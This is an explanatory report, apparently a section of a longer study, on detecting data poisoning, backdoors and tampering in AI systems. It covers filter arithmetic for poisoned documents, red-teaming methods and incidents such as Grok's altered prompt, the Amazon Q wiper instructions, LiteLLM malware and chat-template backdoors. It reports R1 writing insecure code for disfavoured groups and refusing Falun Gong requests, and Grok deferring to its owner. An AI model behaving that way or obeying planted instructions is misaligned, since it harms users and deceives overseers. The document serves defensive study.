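Since scanners struggle with finished models, it would be better to remove poisoned documents before training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about the same number of poisoned documents was enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on six billion to 260 billion tokens. The same pattern held for fine-tuning. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, so larger datasets would give some protection.

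Banerjee and Aarne put the number of poisoned documents at 250, averaging 1,150 tokens each. They make up about 0.0001% of the text in the largest dataset. If the other documents are of similar length, roughly one in 900,000 is poisoned, and a reviewer would have to read about 2.7 million random documents to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Lamerton and Roger's check found poison in samples of 100 conversations only because at least 3% of their data was poisoned.

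### What a 99.9% filter lets through

A filter that scans all the training data avoids the sampling problem, but Banerjee and Aarne calculate that it would have to be extraordinarily accurate. Their example is a model with five trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. If 287,500 poisoned tokens are enough to plant a backdoor and a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker needs to plant 1,000 times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is still only 0.00029% of the data. The table extends their calculation to other filters.

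| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant | Poisoned tokens | Share of the 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.0000003% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 29 million | 0.00003% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287 million | 0.0003% |
| 99.99% | 2.5 million | 2.9 billion | 0.003% |

The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a hypothetical model nearly 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Nobody has shown this, and a complicated behaviour might need more examples than a simple one.

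It also assumes that every poisoned document has the same small chance of getting through. An attacker who can test documents against a copy of the filter would plant only those that pass, and might need just 250. An attacker who has to guess would need to plant 250,000, which is a big operation, and the filter would catch about 249,750 of them. A developer who examined the removed documents would have plenty of evidence of an attack.

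That evidence would be easy to miss among clean text that the filter removed by mistake. Banerjee and Aarne assume for simplicity that there are no such false positives, but a filter that wrongly removed just 0.1% of clean text would discard 100 billion tokens, about 350 times the amount of poison. The developer would therefore need to search the discarded text separately, perhaps for groups of similar documents. With more false positives, the developer would also lose more useful training data.

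### Poison that looks harmless

Filters look for text that seems harmful, so they can miss poisoned data that seems harmless. Banerjee and Aarne report that the Phantom Transfer technique gets poisoned data past defenders who know exactly what the attack is targeting. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic likewise found, in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

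In a related effect called subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes text unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that text picks the trait up. This works only if both models start from the same base model. Developers increasingly train on text written by their own models, so a compromised model could pass a loyalty to its successor through text that looks innocent to a reader. Provenance records could at least show which model wrote the text, so the developer would know which data to discard if that model later turned out to be compromised.

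Banerjee and Aarne think that defenders who already suspect a particular behaviour, such as insecure code, have a better chance of finding the training examples responsible than defenders who screen for everything. This is another reason to keep all the training data. If a filter misses a poisoned document, investigators can still search for it whenever testing turns up a new clue.

Forethought says an attacker might keep adjusting poisoned data until it passes the developer's filter. It suggests that companies could restrict knowledge of how their filters and audits work if research shows that such adjustments give attackers a strong advantage. Khilar's results support this advice. But secrecy makes assurance harder, because outsiders can't judge a check they aren't allowed to see. A developer could partly address this by letting an independent body plant poisoned examples and publish how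 many the filter caught, while keeping the filter private.

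## Trials that compare open-ended with systematic testing

Few researchers have given open-ended and systematic testers the same target. Lamerton and Roger came close with their politician's model, but only their fixed check, not their open-ended auditor, had access to the training data. Most direct comparisons are older studies of ordinary software, in which testers looked for accidental flaws. The AI trials are newer and mainly measure how well a system resists attack.

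### Four ways to search health-record software

*Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Austin, 2011) compared four ways of finding security flaws in OpenEMR and Tolven, two open-source patient record systems. Austin and Laurie Williams also published the comparison as a paper, *One Technique is Not Enough*.

In exploratory testing, people logged in and tried whatever attacks their experience suggested. In systematic testing, they worked through 137 tests written beforehand from the software's requirements. The other two methods used automatic tools. One attacked the running software from outside, and the other, a static analyser, scanned the source code for risky patterns.

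Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied the same four methods to OpenMRS, a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. The table shows how many flaws each method found, with flaws per hour in brackets. Elder and colleagues measured the hourly figures for OpenMRS separately from the totals, as averages for student teams.

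| Method | OpenEMR (2011) | Tolven (2011) | OpenMRS (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 12 (0.40) | 0 (0) | 185 (2.22) |
| Systematic testing | 63 (0.94) | 37 (0.55) | 37 (0.69) |
| Automated attack tool | 710 (71) | 22 (22) | 23 (0.55) |
| Static analysis | 1,321 (32.4) | 50 (2.78) | 823 (1.17) |

In 2011, systematic testing did better than exploratory testing on both systems, and in OpenEMR it found every flaw that exploratory testing found. In 2022, exploratory testing found five times as many flaws as systematic testing, including 165 in the more serious of two classes, compared with 32 for systematic testing.

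### Why the two studies disagree

One reason the totals differ is the number of exploratory testers. A single tester spent 15 hours on Tolven, and six people spent a combined 30 hours on OpenEMR. For OpenMRS, Elder and colleagues pooled the findings of 62 students. The pooled total is about three flaws per student, compared with two per tester in OpenEMR, so group size accounts for most of the difference.

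The test plans also differed. In the 2011 plan, 58 of the 137 tests checked whether the software kept proper logs, and 66 of the 100 flaws found were logging faults. Only five of the 131 tests in the 2022 plan concerned logging. The earlier plan therefore scored high largely because it focused on logging and two systems kept poor logs. Logging faults still matter to anyone worried about tampering, because investigators need the logs afterwards.

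The explorers' total in 2022 also depended heavily on one kind of flaw. Of their 165 serious flaws, 119 were injection flaws, in which software treats a user's typed text as a command. Students found 100 of these in a short time, presumably because finding one unprotected input field led them to try the others. Without the injection flaws, the explorers would still have led 46 to 27. But the systematic testers found flaws in all nine categories that the study covered, while the explorers found them in only seven.

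The hourly rates depend on how researchers count the hours. The 2011 test plan took 60 hours to develop, then six to eight hours to run on each system. Austin counted the full 60 hours for each system. An organisation that already had the plan would have found OpenEMR's 63 flaws in about seven hours, or nine per hour, which is far more than the exploratory testers found. For the automatic tools, the 2011 figures include the time people spent reviewing the results but not the time spent setting up the tools.

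The tools' false alarm rates varied widely, so a scanner's error rate on one target is a poor guide to its error rate on another. Static analysis of Tolven produced 2,315 security warnings, and 98% of them were false. Elder and colleagues checked warnings from two static analysers on OpenMRS and found them right 98% of the time, but one of their automated attack tools was right only 9% of the time.

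Both studies support the conclusion in the title of Austin and Williams's paper, *One Technique is Not Enough*. In the two systems tested in 2011, static analysis found 1,371 flaws, and exploratory testing found only five of them. In OpenMRS, exploratory testers found 157 flaws that no other method found, and systematic testers found 11. *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, which added a third health-record system to Austin's two, came to the same conclusion.

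Tolven is also an example of a misleading clean result. After 15 hours, the explorer had found nothing, while the other three methods found dozens of flaws. Two students on a university course, using both tools and manual testing, later found flaws that all four methods had missed, including one that affected five input fields.

### A certificate that missed common flaws

Austin also tested a compliance framework directly. American healthcare providers could receive federal money for adopting electronic records, but only if they used a certified system. One of the main certifiers had 286 criteria, 46 of which covered security, mostly features such as passwords and encryption. Of the 112 test scripts for security, 52 only required the developer to supply documents as evidence.

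Austin and other researchers attacked OpenEMR and a commercial system and found common flaws that the certifier's scripts would have missed. Smith, Austin and colleagues (2010) warn in *Challenges for Protecting the Privacy of Health Information* that required certification can leave common vulnerabilities undetected. For example, a script might confirm that administrators can restrict what each user sees, but not check whether a user can get around the restriction.

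The certifier's scripts and the 137 tests were both systematic, but the 137 tests were written to find attacks. Austin recommended adding "misuse cases" to the certification scripts, such as a patient trying to edit someone else's record. A framework for AI could likewise require staff to show that they have a data filter and to try to get a poisoned file past it.

### Written test cases and free exploration

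Software researchers have run more controlled experiments on ordinary bugs. In 2007, Itkonen and colleagues planted extra defects in jEdit, a text editor, and asked 79 students to test it. Each student tested one set of features by exploring freely and another by following test cases the student had written beforehand. Both sessions lasted 90 minutes.

The students found an average of 7.04 defects by exploring and 6.37 with test cases, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they had spent about seven hours writing the test cases. Counting that time, they found about 4.7 defects per hour by exploring and about 0.75 with test cases. The test cases also led to twice as many false reports, which included duplicates and defects that did not exist.

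Itkonen and Mäntylä (2013), in *Are Test Cases Needed?*, repeated the experiment with 51 students and no time limit, in case the 90-minute sessions had disadvantaged the test cases. They again found no difference in the number of defects found, and exploratory testing again took less effort and produced fewer false reports.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014), in *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing*, found a much larger difference between the two approaches with the same editor. They divided 70 people, 24 of them professionals, into two equal groups. The exploratory testers found 292 defects, and the group using test cases found 62. The result probably differs from those of the earlier experiments because the 90 minutes this time included writing the test cases, which left the second group much less time for testing.

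The explorers did especially well on difficult defects. They found 30 that appeared only under a combination of three or more conditions, while the other group found two. Serious defects also made up a larger share of what they found, 45% compared with 26%. Students and professionals performed about equally well, perhaps because both knew how a text editor should behave.

These experiments favour exploration when a team will test something once and has little time. They provide less evidence about checks that an organisation runs repeatedly, since it needs to write those only once. Itkonen and Mäntylä add that test cases help large organisations manage and control their testing.

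### Red teams with instructions

AI red teams can also follow a plan. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google in which a program wrote the testers' instructions by combining up to five settings. These included which rule the tester should try to get the model to break, how hard to push, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking for information. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the program also chose a demographic group. The tester picked the topic and the words. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with one model.

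The researchers then compared the topics of these conversations with those from two exercises with looser instructions, one at Anthropic and one at DEF CON. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each exercise and sorted them into 20 groups by meaning. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions did not lead to broader coverage. Anthropic's testers often focused on crime and other malicious uses, and DEF CON's on passwords and personal data, although the organisers had not made these the main targets. Google's testers mostly covered race and gender bias, as instructed.

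However, the data do not show that the planned exercise was broader. Its three largest groups contain 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's exercise and 43% for DEF CON's. The exercises also used different models and different people, and the researchers compared what testers talked about rather than how many faults they found. The comparison suggests that detailed instructions let planners decide where testers look.

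All three exercises largely overlooked software and image analysis. Weidinger and colleagues also sorted 3,165 real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly, and 426 of these were in a group about those topics. That group contained only 11 conversations from DEF CON, one from Anthropic and none from the Google exercise. Some backdoors make a model write insecure code, so a red team that overlooks software could easily miss one.

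Because the researchers' program varied race and gender systematically, the planned exercise did reveal a pattern that free exploration would probably have missed. No race or gender by itself made a significant difference to how often the model produced hateful or stereotyped answers. But certain combinations did, and the model was more likely to stereotype women of colour than white men.

An auditor could search for a secret loyalty in the same way, although the number of names and conditions to combine would again be a problem. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions may hinder specialists, who could treat the instructions as starting points instead.

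Even loose instructions affect what red teams find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that changing the area of risk named in the instructions affects what testers bring out about as much as changing the model does. The paper concludes that readers need the instructions to interpret an attack success rate, and that they cannot compare exercises that used different instructions. Two equally skilled red teams could therefore disagree about a model because they received different instructions.

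Planners can also combine a checklist with free exploration. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an automated attacker for testing AI agents against prompt injection. The attacker adapts its attacks as it goes and uses a catalogue of 34 techniques to guide its search. It succeeded with 31 of them, compared with 22 for the best of three rival attackers and 28 for the three rivals together. The rivals succeeded with the three techniques that AutoPI missed, so covering the whole catalogue took more than one attacker.

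### Old attacks and new ones

Government tests of agent hijacking show more clearly how a fixed test can become outdated. In agent hijacking, an attacker uses prompt injection to make an AI agent do something its user did not ask for. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks much better than the version before it. CAISI then organised a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model, and NIST reports that the attacks' success rate "increased dramatically".

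Anyone who saw only the first result would have overestimated the upgrade's security. But the tests did not compare fixed and open-ended testing on equal terms, because the developer had had time to deal with the old, fixed attacks, while the new ones targeted the upgraded model. Once the red team had written the new attacks, other testers could run them as a fixed test too.

Some of a real attacker's advantage comes from persistence. In its account of the government's tests, the software company Weights & Biases says that repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. A fixed procedure can easily include repeated attempts, so this increase is not an argument for improvisation.

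*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) similarly reports that jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had passed fixed tests failed when stronger attackers could adapt to them.

A later competition showed how open-ended attacks can improve a fixed test. CAISI, which ran it with partners including the security company Gray Swan, describes it in NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Gray Swan retried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition. Attacks that had first worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had first worked on weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. A fixed test is therefore much more useful if testers build it from attacks that worked on the most robust models.

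### AI agents as explorers

Exploratory testing has usually required skilled and expensive people, but AI agents are changing that. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a trial on an organisation's live network in which an AI agent called ARTEMIS performed well against the human professionals and cost far less.

The conditions were easier than in a real attack because the organisation's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Participants had at most ten hours of active work, although most penetration tests last one or two weeks, and there were too few participants for reliable statistical comparisons. Both the people and the agents looked for ways into the network, so the trial compares two kinds of explorer. It is still relevant to the dispute over frameworks because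 cheaper exploration weakens the argument that organisations can only afford checklists.

More recent AI models have found flaws that human experts missed. Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview can find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own in a very wide range of software. Its best-documented success against expert review was finding a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that an international team designed the scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

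In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had found while working with one researcher. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the model halved HAWK's key strength in 60 hours for about $100,000. Because experts measure key strength in bits, an attack that should take 2¹²⁸ steps would take only 2⁶⁴. PostQuantum.com reports that HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement.

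The attack uses a previously unused symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Anthropic's published code works only against HAWK-256, a smaller version, and should recover a key in under four hours on a 96-core server. Mythos Preview also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result affects any system in use. A cryptographer's blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considers the two very different in quality.

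HAWK had already been through open-ended testing, because cryptographers who review a scheme choose their own attacks. The result shows that a better open-ended tester can succeed where earlier ones failed, but not that open-ended testing is better than a checklist. It is also a reason to be cautious about tests that find nothing, since HAWK had two years of expert scrutiny, far more than any AI model receives before release.

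### From accidental flaws to tampering

In all of these trials, researchers counted weaknesses and did not examine whether someone had already tampered with the system. The number of weaknesses found per hour is a poor guide to how quickly the same testers would find a compromise. Testers using the four methods found more than 1,000 flaws in OpenMRS in total, and finding one flaw often led them to others. A compromised model may have only one backdoor, and in that case testers have no clues to follow until they come close to the trigger.

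In the text-editor experiments, the researchers planted some of the defects, and the explorers did well on those that needed several conditions at once. However, the researchers did not design those defects to escape a search. Someone planting a backdoor can choose a trigger that has nothing to do with ordinary use, so experienced testers' knowledge of where programmers tend to make mistakes might not help them find it. Explorers would probably keep their advantage only if the backdoor left clues for them to follow up.

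The figures on false reports don't apply to compromised AI systems either. In the experiment by Afzal and colleagues, about 8% of the exploratory testers' reports were false, compared with 42% for the group using test cases. The researchers could usually identify a false report by checking whether the defect existed, but confirming that a model gives a strange answer does not show whether anyone planted that behavior.

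Different testing methods probably find different problems in AI systems too. No single method covers all of a model's data, weights, software and prompt. The health-record studies apply almost directly to the software, which is ordinary code, but not to the weights.

Instructions are likely to affect what red teams look for in AI systems too. Similarly, AI auditors in *AuditBench* read Petri's results and then spent their time on the concerns those results raised. An organisation that asks a red team to look for bias towards foreign governments should not treat a clean report as evidence that the system has no bias towards the organisation's own executives.

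The results on old and new attacks apply only partly to poisoned models, because the attacker and defender act in a different order. A hacker who hijacks an agent acts after the developer has chosen a defence, whereas someone who poisons a model usually acts before the final tests. Acting second gives the testers an advantage as long as the attacker cannot predict their checks.

The design of Itkonen's experiments would suit a direct trial. Each auditor would examine one set of models freely and another with a fixed procedure, with the sets swapped for half of the auditors. The sets would include clean models, and the organisers would record preparation time separately from testing time. The results would show which approach finds more backdoors in a single audit and how many audits it takes to make a fixed procedure worth the time it took to write.

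## How real compromises of AI systems were discovered

Several real compromises of AI systems have become public, along with accounts of who noticed them and how. In the confirmed cases, someone tampered with the text or software around a model, such as a system prompt or a downloaded package. Claims that someone tampered with a well-known model's training are much harder to confirm.

### An early-morning change to Grok's prompt

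On 14 May 2025, users of the social network X noticed that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked Grok for a player's statistics and got a reply that strayed onto the subject. Grok kept giving such replies for a few hours.

The following evening, xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). BetaNews' *Elon Musk’s xAI admits Grok AI was manipulated* attributes the change to an employee, though Gizmodo called it "a real mystery" who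 was responsible. xAI presumably had a record of the change, since it could give the time so precisely, but there is no sign that this record alerted anyone before users complained.

xAI promised stricter checks on employees and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll around this time, and xAI did not initially say whether the May change was responsible. Once users know that someone has tampered with a chatbot, they can't easily tell which of its other strange answers have the same cause.

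Publishing the prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but only if the published prompts are the ones in use. An employee who can bypass the review process might also be able to change the live prompt without changing the public copy.

### Malicious code in two AI tools

Amazon Q is an AI assistant that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, someone added instructions to the extension meant to make the assistant wipe users' data. A person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that the attack began on 13 July with a proposed change to the extension's public source code. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the person was then given "admin credentials on a silver platter". Amazon released the altered version on 17 July. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000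 times since its launch.

Amazon didn't notice the malicious change to its AI coding agent for six days. According to mbgsec's *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (2025), outside security researchers warned Amazon on 23 July that someone might be able to change the code without approval. Amazon's security staff investigated and found in the project's history that someone had already done so. Amazon released a clean version on 24 July.

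AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token in Amazon's build system had overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code, which the build system automatically included in the next release. Amazon revoked the token, removed the code and withdrew the altered version. The code did no damage because a syntax error prevented it from running.

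Amazon also published the hash of the altered version so that customers could identify it. Before 23 July, a matching hash would have falsely reassured them, because the altered version was Amazon's official release.

The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 did more damage. LiteLLM is a free package that lets software use AI models from many companies, and developers install it 15 to 20 million times a week. Attackers uploaded two altered versions to PyPI, the main public library of packages for the Python programming language. The added code stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

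An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch discovered the attack by accident. A plugin in the engineer's code editor automatically installed one of the altered versions six minutes after its upload. A bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer froze, with about 11,000 processes running. The engineer restarted the computer and investigated with the AI assistant Claude Code. The investigation seemed routine at first but ended with a full analysis of the malware (FutureSearch, 2026).

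FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says that the altered package had no matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page. An automatic comparison of PyPI and GitHub could have revealed this immediately. When FutureSearch and others raised the alarm on GitHub, hundreds of bots flooded the discussion and the owner's account closed it. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the account.

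Other researchers learned of the attack by watching the attackers. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, Adnan Khan was monitoring TeamPCP's Telegram channel when the group announced a large attack and hinted that the target was popular. Rami McCarthy then identified the target as LiteLLM and published details within hours.

PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package a little over an hour later, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). By then, users had downloaded the altered versions more than 119,000 times. Trend Micro (2026) credits the discovery to "a sloppy hacker". Without the hacker's bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

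The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's developers used to scan their code for security problems. They had compromised Trivy, which exposed the token that the developers used to publish new versions of LiteLLM. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the software, were safe because the image specified exact versions of the packages it needed, according to the company's statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026).

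LiteLLM's developers paused new releases while they reviewed their suppliers, and later replaced their long-lived publishing token with short-lived ones. PyPI advised users to wait before installing any new version, for example for three days. That would have protected them from the malware in LiteLLM, which was available for only two and a half hours. But the advice works only if someone else examines new versions during the wait, and this malware was discovered because it crashed the computer of an engineer who hadn't waited.

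### Tampering in model files and agent instructions

Model files can also contain malicious additions. In November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the model hub Hugging Face and found five malicious models from two sources, downloaded 2,428 times in total (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the number of victims may be lower.

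All five were in GGUF, a common file format for running language models on a personal computer. Each file contains a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can use the template to add instructions that the user never sees, without changing the model's weights.

A source called timdedid made a template that checks the user's message for a certain phrase. If it finds the phrase, it inserts a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. This is a backdoor with a trigger, but it is in readable code.

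The other source, Mir2k, hid a remote-control program for Windows at the end of two model files. Software that runs GGUF models ignores anything after the weights, so the models worked normally. On 26 November, days after uploading the files, Mir2k changed the files' templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract and start the hidden program. Düzgün ran the scan on the day Mir2k changed the templates.

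Ordinary antivirus software could miss both hidden programs. Mir2k had put about half a megabyte of filler after one of them, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would find nothing. Mir2k had compressed the other, which removed the patterns that antivirus software detects. Düzgün's tool calculates from the file's header where the weights should end and flags anything after that point, so it can find hidden data without matching it to known malware. The tool can also rebuild a clean copy of the file.

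Security researchers had already shown in 2025 that attackers could hide instructions in these templates, so Düzgün's scan is another example of a fixed check that grew out of earlier, more open-ended work. Hugging Face users can avoid half of the problem by choosing Safetensors, another common format, because its software rejects files with extra data at the end. Safetensors models still come with chat templates, which could contain malicious instructions.

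The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million, or about 1.5 per million, but this rate covers only a particular kind of tampering. The scan included only models still online, so it left out any that Hugging Face had already removed. It also couldn't detect backdoors in the weights. Searching for those would require running something like Microsoft's scanner on each model, which would take far more computing.

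Attackers can also change the instructions of an agent that is already installed. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (November 2026) describes how this happened to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some users had installed Haiou, a set of files presented as a way to remove Codex's restrictions. Haiou also made lasting changes to the agent's trusted instructions so that its answers contained advertisements. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) reports that the advertisements were for a service that sells access to AI models.

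The security company Check Point discovered the advertising. Drimel (2026) explains in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that ordinary language in prompts and configuration files can alter an agent's later behaviour without any conventional malicious code. A tool that looks only for malicious programs could therefore miss such instructions. Comparing the instruction file with an earlier copy would reveal a change, but these users had asked for one, so they would have had to read the new instructions to find the part they had not agreed to.

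### Jailbreak text and DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim of real data poisoning concerns DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a GitHub collection of jailbreak prompts for more than 25 models. Pliny then asked R1 to research what he had said about "liberating" AI models and to liberate itself in the same way. R1 dropped its usual restrictions, even without internet access.

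In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on Pliny's collection. They note that a participant in an online discussion predicted in July 2024 that poisoned text would take about six months to affect new models. Banerjee and Aarne cite the case as evidence that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already happening.

Figueroa and Pliny inferred the poisoning from R1's behaviour and have not shown any training records. R1 could instead have learned about Pliny from news articles or social media posts and imitated what it had read. Figueroa and Pliny also don't report trying the same request with an invented jailbreaker's name. If that had worked just as well, Pliny's collection would probably not have been the cause.

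Pliny also announced a jailbreak of Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some observers described it as data poisoning, but according to The Stack, Pliny had said that the attack used the model's search tool to find text he had put on the internet months earlier. This kind of attack is prompt injection, which does not change the model itself.

DeepSeek could check whether R1's training data included Pliny's collection. To show that the collection caused the behaviour, it would also need to train a comparison model without that text. This would be expensive for a full-sized model, but an experiment with a smaller one might give useful evidence. Even then, people could disagree about whether posting jailbreaks publicly counts as an attack, since DeepSeek chose to use the text.

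### Insecure code for politically sensitive customers

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that R1 wrote less secure code when its prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model rated the security of the code, and it identified insecure code correctly 91% of the time in a comparison with human ratings of 85 answers.

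R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't mention a customer. A Western model that CrowdStrike also tested did so 16% of the time, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%, although the location had nothing to do with the tasks.

This example alone is not very strong evidence. Each customer description produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 insecure answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions to compare, a few such differences would be likely even if the customer had no effect. CrowdStrike also found significant increases for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, which is more convincing.

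The size of the effect is less clear. CrowdStrike describes the increase as up to 50%, but the increase in the Tibet example is 43%. When the first results appeared in September, a summary in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) reported nearly twice as many flaws for some groups.

R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. In some of these cases, its written reasoning contained a detailed plan for the code, but it then refused to write it. CrowdStrike had tested the public weights directly, without the filters that DeepSeek might use in its own app, so the refusals must have come from the model itself.

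CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine why the code became less secure, but it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. A Chinese regulation requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. R1 might then have learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general, which could have affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere.

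The test falls between red teaming and a structured framework. The researchers used a fixed grid of prompts that anyone could run again, but they first had to guess that politically sensitive words might matter. They acknowledge that this was fairly easy to anticipate for a Chinese model. They would probably have missed a trigger unrelated to politics.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

Two months after the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes buying a month's subscription for $22.50 and reproducing the behaviour on the first attempt. When Willison asked Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Grok 4 is almost certainly the deployed model that *AIs with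 Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions.

Grok consulted the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk, as a model with a secret loyalty might, but it displayed its searches. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) explains that the system prompt contained no instruction to follow him. Willison guessed that nobody had intended the behaviour.

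xAI later gave a similar explanation. When a user asked what Grok thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Because it knew that xAI had made it, it then looked for the views of xAI or Musk. The company changed the system prompt, and Willison quotes a new line telling Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. xAI also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, which suggests that the cause was at least partly in the model's training.

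### What would prove tampering

CrowdStrike and Willison showed that the models behaved strangely, but couldn't show whether anyone had made them do so on purpose. Running more prompts would measure the behaviour more accurately, but wouldn't show whether it was deliberate.

For R1, the most useful evidence would be the training data and copies of the model saved at different stages. If the copies wrote equally secure code for everyone until DeepSeek began its political training, that training would be the likely cause. Investigators could then read its examples. Examples that paired Tibet with insecure code would suggest that someone had planted them, while only ordinary political material would support CrowdStrike's theory of an accident. Investigators would still need to know who had added the examples and what those people had been told to achieve.

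To find out whether xAI trained Grok 4 to agree with Musk, investigators would need the examples and scoring rules used in training. If the rules rewarded agreement with him, records of who wrote and approved them could show whether this was intentional. The company's approval of the rules would not clear it, because Musk controls xAI and would benefit from the behaviour.

The earlier Grok incident was much easier to explain because someone had changed the prompt at a particular time. xAI could compare the altered prompt with the approved one, whereas there was no approved version of Grok 4 without the suspicious behaviour to compare against. Because xAI investigated itself, outsiders still had to take its word that the change was unauthorised.

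Even with ordinary software, experts sometimes disagree about whether a package is malicious. GCVE's public record of the LiteLLM attack, *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), gained conflicting reports in October 2026 about a much later version, 1.107.0. The record contains a warning to treat any system with that version as compromised, but also a report from Amazon's scanner, which found no code for stealing credentials or opening a backdoor. Other experts can at least check the package's code to resolve the disagreement.

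### Who noticed first

The table sorts the eight cases by how someone first noticed them. The Hugging Face models count as one case because the same scan found them all.

| Means of discovery | Confirmed compromises | Suspected but unproven | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's red team | None | None | 0 |
| Routine control | None | None | 0 |
| Automated scan | Malicious models on Hugging Face | None | 1 |
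| Outside researcher | Amazon Q; Haiou | Pliny's text and DeepSeek-R1; DeepSeek-R1's insecure code | 4 |
| User | Grok's system prompt | Grok 4 and Musk's opinions | 2 |
| Accident | LiteLLM | None | 1 |

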